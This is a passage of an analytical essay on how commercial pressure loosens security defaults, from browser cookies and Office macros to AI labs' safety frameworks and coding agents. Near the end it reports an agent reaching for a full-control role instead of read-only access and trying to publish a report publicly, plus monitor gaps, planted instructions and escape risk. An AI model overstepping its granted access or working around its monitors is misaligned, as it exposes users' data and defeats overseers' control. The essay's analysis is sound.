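| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause | Regular reports on overall risk; public but non-binding safety goals |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | | An additional set of capability levels to track |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request outside review |
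| July 2026 | Anthropic | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | Must disclose each redaction |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | | Outside assessors work inside the company |

Companies loosened some of their limits after having trouble complying with them. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between rounds because rushing made the tests worse. It also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, in the same month the standard took effect. It said it was more worried about large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards than about the few employees able to steal the model.

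OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still restricts political uses of its products under other rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading key risks and that its list of changes was incomplete.

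Critics also dispute where companies set these thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's most serious level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, while Anthropic's requires only double its earlier rate. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models in four weeks, which would take about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate. A company that produced one in ten weeks would be near Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's. The article adds that OpenAI certifies its own results and used no outside evaluators in this category for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's threshold is not simple to apply either, and the company redefined it in both April and July 2026.

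### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

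OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many tasks involving Astra also stopped, but those that met stricter security rules continued. New monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in either August statement.

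OpenAI was responding both to its framework and to a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's own systems were involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company would also revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, with stronger protections that its *Safety overview* describes. OpenAI therefore accepted a real setback, but only for a short time, and a six-month pause would be a much harder test.

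### Tiered access

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI let ordinary users use Astra for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but not to create attacks. Trusted users in a programme called Daybreak would eventually be able to do more. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, as a product release.

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

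Limiting a capability to approved customers may be profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security firms would pay $50 million a year for a model that can write attacks, and that releasing it to everyone would cost the company $80 million in expected lawsuits and lost reputation. Full release loses $30 million, and blocking the capability for everyone earns nothing. If the company instead approves firms that would pay $40 million, spends $5 million on vetting them and expects $10 million of harm from leaks, it gains $25 million. In this example, tiered access is the most profitable option and also fairly safe.

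Companies have less reason to keep safeguards strict if they annoy ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack, and a programmer whose work the model keeps refusing may go to a rival. OpenAI also has a reason to approve more applicants for access, since each one brings in revenue. Tiered access, which Anthropic described in 2023 as something for "limited cases" such as a small group of cancer researchers, had become a way of selling a flagship model by 2026.

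Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only Anthropic's safeguards keep Fable's users from Mythos's abilities. Anyone who gets past those safeguards gains the abilities without having applied for access.

### US controls on release in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result licensing in practice.

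These measures did not affect all competitors equally. The framework depends on each company's consent, while the export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks and left its rivals' on sale. In the two-vendor model from the first section, a rule can make strictness commercially viable if it applies to both vendors, but customers move to the unrestricted vendor if it applies to only one. Outsiders can't easily check whether the government treats companies alike, because it was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

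Other laws apply more evenly but require less. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet such obligations. Companies can still choose weak policies under these laws.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

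| Proposal | Main difference |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Requiring approval before release would bind American competitors equally, which no company's own policy can do.

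### Open-weight models

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that further training costing less than 1% of the original could almost certainly undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

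The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. US companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to a report by two Republican House committee chairs, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would reduce commercial use of the models in the United States but would not stop criminals from downloading them.

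One company's limit therefore delays access to a dangerous ability but does not prevent it permanently. If open-weight models take six months to match Astra at writing attacks (an invented figure), OpenAI's restrictions give software makers six months to find and repair flaws using the same model. That time is valuable, and it is much of OpenAI's argument for giving defenders access first. A delay helps less against biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population as quickly as a company can update its software.

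Open-weight models also affect the competitor clauses. If one developer published a model that met Anthropic's threshold for automated research and could not show that the risk was contained, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply. OpenAI could consider relaxing its safeguards, but it would have to show that this did not meaningfully add to the risk, which would be easier to argue once anyone could download an equally dangerous model.

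## What the cases share and where they differ

The table counts the years from the release of the looser design to the first stricter default that reached most of a platform's users.

| Case | Strict default | Who wanted it looser | Evidence of a commercial motive | Harm | Years until tightening | What made tightening possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-origin policy and CORS | Scripts cannot read other origins' data | Website developers | Weak | Careless settings expose logged-in users' data | 27, for `document.domain` | Few pages still needed it |
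| Third-party cookies | None in browsers; a 1997 standard tried to set one | Advertising networks | Fairly strong | Tracking across sites | 23 in Safari; not yet in Chrome | Apple did not sell much advertising on other companies' sites |
| Browser plug-ins | Java's sandbox; none for ActiveX | Microsoft and outside developers | Strong for ActiveX itself, weaker for its lack of a sandbox | Spyware and mass infections | 8 to a stricter ActiveX prompt; 19 to a Microsoft browser without ActiveX | HTML5 replaced most uses |
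| Office macros | None; Word ran them from the start | Microsoft, and customers who automated their work | Moderate, from a second-hand account | Viruses and other malware | 27 from the first widespread virus | Labels on downloaded files; customers had few alternatives |
| Windows prompts and kernel access | A prompt before any program gains administrator rights | Users; for the kernel, antivirus makers | Moderate | Malware can gain these rights silently; 8.5 million machines crashed in 2024 | Not yet by default | An outage started the move out of the kernel |
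| Phone app permissions | A sandbox for each app | Developers and advertisers | Strong for Facebook, weak for Android | Data on up to 87 million Facebook users | 5 for Facebook friends' data; 9 for the iPhone's advertising identifier | The owner controlled access to the data |
| Coding agents | Approval before each command | Users, and companies selling faster work | Fairly strong | Deleted work and exposed credentials; no count | Not yet | |
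| Browser agents | None common to all makers | Makers, and users with tasks across sites | Weak | Leaks in tests; no count of victims | Not yet | |
| Published capability limits | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | The companies, citing rivals | Strong on rivalry, none on revenue | None recorded | Not yet | |

### Six explanations

The slow cases suggest that a loose default lasts as long as people depend on it. Old web pages delayed the change to `document.domain`, and Korean banks delayed their customers' move to a safer version of Windows. App Tracking Transparency fits this explanation worst. Apps that sold advertising relied on the iPhone's identifier, yet Apple enforced the new rule ten months after announcing it. The apps stayed because they needed iPhone owners more than they needed the identifier. Dependence protects a loose default mainly when the people who depend on it can leave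 or complain to someone with power over the platform.

A safer substitute clearly helped phase out plug-ins, since websites could drop Flash once browsers played video themselves. Chrome kept third-party cookies partly because the replacements earned websites less. But Safari blocked them without offering advertisers an equivalent, so a substitute is not always necessary.

Control by a single company does not fully explain which platforms tightened their security. Microsoft alone decides how Windows prompts its users, yet it loosened the default in 2009 and in 2026 was still shipping the stronger replacement turned off by default. By contrast, Adobe and several competing browser makers agreed on an end date for Flash and kept to it.

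Anderson's argument centers on who bears the harm. It fits cookies and macros well, as well as Google's removal of plug-ins, whose crashes users were likely to blame on Chrome. It fits coding agents least well, because developers turn off the prompts even though they may lose their own files. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had either done so at some point or told it to stop asking about shell commands. People loosen the default even at their own risk because interruptions are certain and losing a project is unlikely.

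Visible incidents have sometimes brought change quickly. Microsoft started moving antivirus products out of the kernel within about a year of the CrowdStrike outage, but it did not block macros from the internet by default until 23 years after the Melissa virus.

Finally, a platform may tighten a default when strictness helps its own business, as strictness probably helped Apple when it refused Flash and restricted tracking. Chrome's third-party cookies don't fit this pattern well. The CMA thought that removing them could strengthen Google's advertising business, but it intervened because of that possibility, and Google kept the cookies.

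In most of the successful changes, either hardly anyone still needed the old access, as with `document.domain` and Flash in its last years, or the owner could impose the disruption on people who had no alternative, as with the iPhone's identifier and, by 2022, Office macros. This pattern comes from the cases it explains, so it still needs testing on others.

### Four outcomes

In some cases, a platform never adopts a strict rule. Browsers accepted third-party cookies from the start, and most browser agents launched without a firm boundary between websites. Trail of Bits wrote that with these agents "we're essentially starting the security journey over again", because the attacks it used resembled ones that people had spent years learning to stop on websites.

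In other cases, such as CORS and phone permissions, the strict rule stays and the platform adds explicit exceptions. These exceptions can at least be observed. A server that shares data through CORS indicates this in a header, so Chen and colleagues could count the mistakes from outside. The clauses about less careful competitors in AI companies' policies are also exceptions, but another company's conduct triggers them.

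A rule can also survive in name while users approve everything. This happened with ActiveX dialogues and Word's "Enable Content" button, and to a large extent with the prompts in Claude Code. Outsiders have trouble detecting this because every harmful action comes with a record of the user's consent, and the company can truthfully report that the user makes every decision.

In the last outcome, the platform restores the strict rule, or imposes one it should have had earlier, but usually leaves some exceptions. Websites can still re-enable `document.domain` with a header, Edge can still run ActiveX for old company sites, and Office still trusts files that OneDrive has synced.

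One product can go through several of these outcomes, as Word did when it moved from no rule on macros to warnings and then to a block. Claude Code's auto mode does not fit any of the four neatly, because each action is now allowed or blocked based on a model's judgement at the time.

### Defaults that held

We cannot tell from these cases how often commercial pressure loosens a default, because well-known failures are much easier to find than defaults that stayed strict. As a hypothetical example, suppose platform makers set 200 strict defaults and loosen 20 under pressure. A history of famous failures might include six of those 20 and none of the other 180. Its readers would conclude that strict defaults are always loosened, even though nine in ten stayed strict.

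Several separation rules have survived, though few people write about them because they mostly work. Browsers still stop a script from reading another site's data without permission, 31 years after Netscape introduced the rule. Android still runs each app under its own user ID. Kernel patch protection outlasted a public campaign against it by the two largest antivirus companies.

The record can also miss failures. Yandex linked people's browsing to their apps for eight years before researchers published the method, and other companies may have found similar gaps that nobody else has noticed.

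The evidence about motives is uneven for a different reason. Microsoft's memos about Netscape and Facebook's emails about developers became public through lawsuits. A "weak" rating in the table may therefore mean only that nobody has forced the company to release its emails. For AI agents, much of the evidence of harm in real use comes from the companies that make them, which choose what to disclose.

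A fairer sample would start with a complete list of defaults, such as the 134 permissions in Android 2.2, and track each one over time, whether or not anything went wrong.

### What formal models predict

Economists' models differ on whether competition makes platforms more secure. Their results do not depend on which failures people remember, but they depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

In *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024), two firms decide what share of their products' flaws to fix and then compete for customers. Hackers prefer the firm with more customers. If the firms charge for their products, they fix too few flaws, both because they do not bear all of their customers' losses and because better security leads to lower prices. When products are insecure, a firm that gains customers becomes a more attractive target, which puts off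 other customers who understand the risk, so price cuts win less business. Fixing the flaws makes price cuts more effective, which gives both firms a reason to hold back on security.

Let *L* be each customer's loss from a successful attack, *D* the firm's own loss, *k* the cost of fixing flaws, *h* the hackers' gain per customer, and *m* the share of customers who can judge security. The share of flaws that would be best for firms and customers together is

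*h*(*L* + 2*D*) / (2*k* + *h*(*L* + 2*D*))

while the share that each firm chooses is

*h*(4*D* − *mL*) / (6*k* + *h*(4*D* − *mL*)).

If *m* is one half and every other parameter is 1, the firms fix 37% of the flaws, although fixing 60% would be best. If the customers' loss then doubles, the best share rises to 67%, but the share the firms fix falls to 33%. More informed customers also lead to less security in this model, the opposite of what Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market would imply. That result can change if better security brings new customers into the market.

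The model gives a different result for free products funded by advertising. The firms cannot compete on price, so they use security to win informed users from each other. If there are many such users, or each is worth a lot to advertisers, the firms may spend too much on security.

The number of competitors has no consistent effect on security either. De Cornière and Taylor find that a monopolist selling to the whole market chooses the best level of security, because it can charge customers for the protection. Security is worse with two firms, but improves when a third enters.

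Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reaches the opposite conclusion about monopoly. In Jo's model, browser makers give their product away and users divide among them according to how secure each browser is. A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have no alternative. With *n* makers, each provides security in proportion to

√((*n* − 1) / *n*²)

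which is 0.5 for two makers and 0.4 for five. Security is therefore a fifth lower with five competitors than with two, since each has less to gain from outdoing the others. It also falls as more users become too loyal to switch.

Jo tested this on 586 browser flaws that vendors repaired between 2007 and 2016. With one fewer competitor in the market, a vendor released its repair about five days sooner, though the effect was weaker for a dominant vendor. Three-quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer, so the result depends heavily on Microsoft's behaviour. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found the same pattern in data from 2009 to 2018. In an earlier study, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), more competition instead led to faster repairs. That study covered many kinds of software and measured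 competition by the number of vendors affected by the same flaw, so both results may be right for their own markets.

Two models by the economist Daniel Arce are more favourable to competition. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) assumes that users leave a platform if a rival protects them better, so competing platforms have to match each other's security. They can provide only as much protection as they can afford. If a platform earns $30 million before security costs and complete protection would cost $50 million (invented figures), it can stop at most 60% of attacks without making a loss.

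Arce's *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (2026) adds hackers who choose their targets. Rival platforms' defences again rise and fall together. Better defences win users, but the larger platform then attracts more attacks. His example is Microsoft, which began its monthly security updates in October 2003, after the Nimda and Blaster worms, while Linux sellers were promoting their systems as safer.

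*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies pay for its mistakes, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. They spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little because it cannot collect the full value of making the model safer. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful.

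All of these models treat security as something a company pays for, such as more engineers or faster repairs. But a separation norm also makes the product do less, which is why customers left the stricter vendor in the two-vendor example from the first section. The models therefore explain how companies repair flaws better than they explain whether companies choose a strict default.

### Models of an AI race

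Models of competition between AI developers focus on speed, where a cautious company does fall behind. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. With three labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

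Gan starts from a published scenario in which three labs need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. In his model, a common rule chosen for the labs' joint benefit would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so much of the danger remains. Adding more labs makes each one race harder.

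The size of these effects depends on the scenario, and Gan describes his numbers as illustrative. He fitted the strength of the contest so that racing labs would behave as the scenario assumes, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more informative than the exact figures. It also explains why Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development.

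*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When the danger is low, both firms racing at full speed is a stable outcome, and firms that start out tied cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. This holds even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

Together, the models suggest that competition raises security when customers can see it, can switch, and give up little usefulness to get it. Competition is more likely to lower security when the harm falls on others or when being first is worth a great deal. Some of the less favourable conditions apply to AI agents. Companies mostly charge for them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many possible harms from AI fall on third parties. It adds that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious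 rivals, and that there is little evidence of how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

### How AI agents differ from earlier platforms

The most important difference is probably that an agent's usefulness depends directly on its access. A game works without reading the user's letters, and HTML5 let websites play video without giving them broad access to the computer. But an agent that sorts someone's email has to read it. As Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out, a browser agent may need access to everything its user can see to be as useful as possible. This makes limits harder to keep, because loosening them improves the product itself.

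An agent also chooses its own actions, whereas a macro follows instructions its author wrote, which a security company can examine before anyone opens the document. Anthropic describes a case in which staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped both actions. Someone writing a fixed list of permissions would have had to anticipate these actions to block them, and a list that simply allowed uploads would have let Claude publish the report.

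Unlike Word's macro block, auto mode makes probabilistic judgements, and improving it can create new gaps. After Anthropic strengthened it against Apollo Research's attacks, it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Unreliable detection also weakens the incentive to invest in defence. In Arce's 2026 model, a growing platform has reason to strengthen its monitoring only if the share of hackers targeting it exceeds

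*c* / (2*av*)

where *c* is the cost of monitoring, *v* is the value at stake in a breach and *a* is the share of attacks that monitoring detects. If *c* is 40 and *v* is 100, the threshold is 20% with perfect detection but 40% if monitoring catches only half the attacks.

One advantage of screening is that it gives users less reason to switch the protection off. Windows could only show the user a prompt or show nothing, so a stricter setting meant more interruptions. A classifier can allow a routine test and block a deletion without prompting the user about either.

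The makers of agents can change a default much faster than older platforms could, which makes limits easier both to remove and to restore. Google made the change to `document.domain` 19 months after proposing it. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and started the change a week later. It could tighten the rules just as quickly after a serious incident, without breaking millions of old web pages or spreadsheets.

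That freedom may shrink as customers build their work around the looser default. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, and Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If Claude Code went back to asking permission for every command, Nuro's agents would stop at the first request and wait until morning for someone to approve it.

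Finally, the agent may work against its own limits. Criminals looked for ways round the macro block, whereas Claude itself looks for another route when auto mode blocks it. Anthropic intends this, and the new route is usually safer. But the same persistence could take an agent past a limit if someone has planted instructions for it or if the model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Gan assumes that more capable models are more likely to have such goals and better able to escape control. If he is right, a limit that holds for one model may fail for its successor even though nobody has loosened it.
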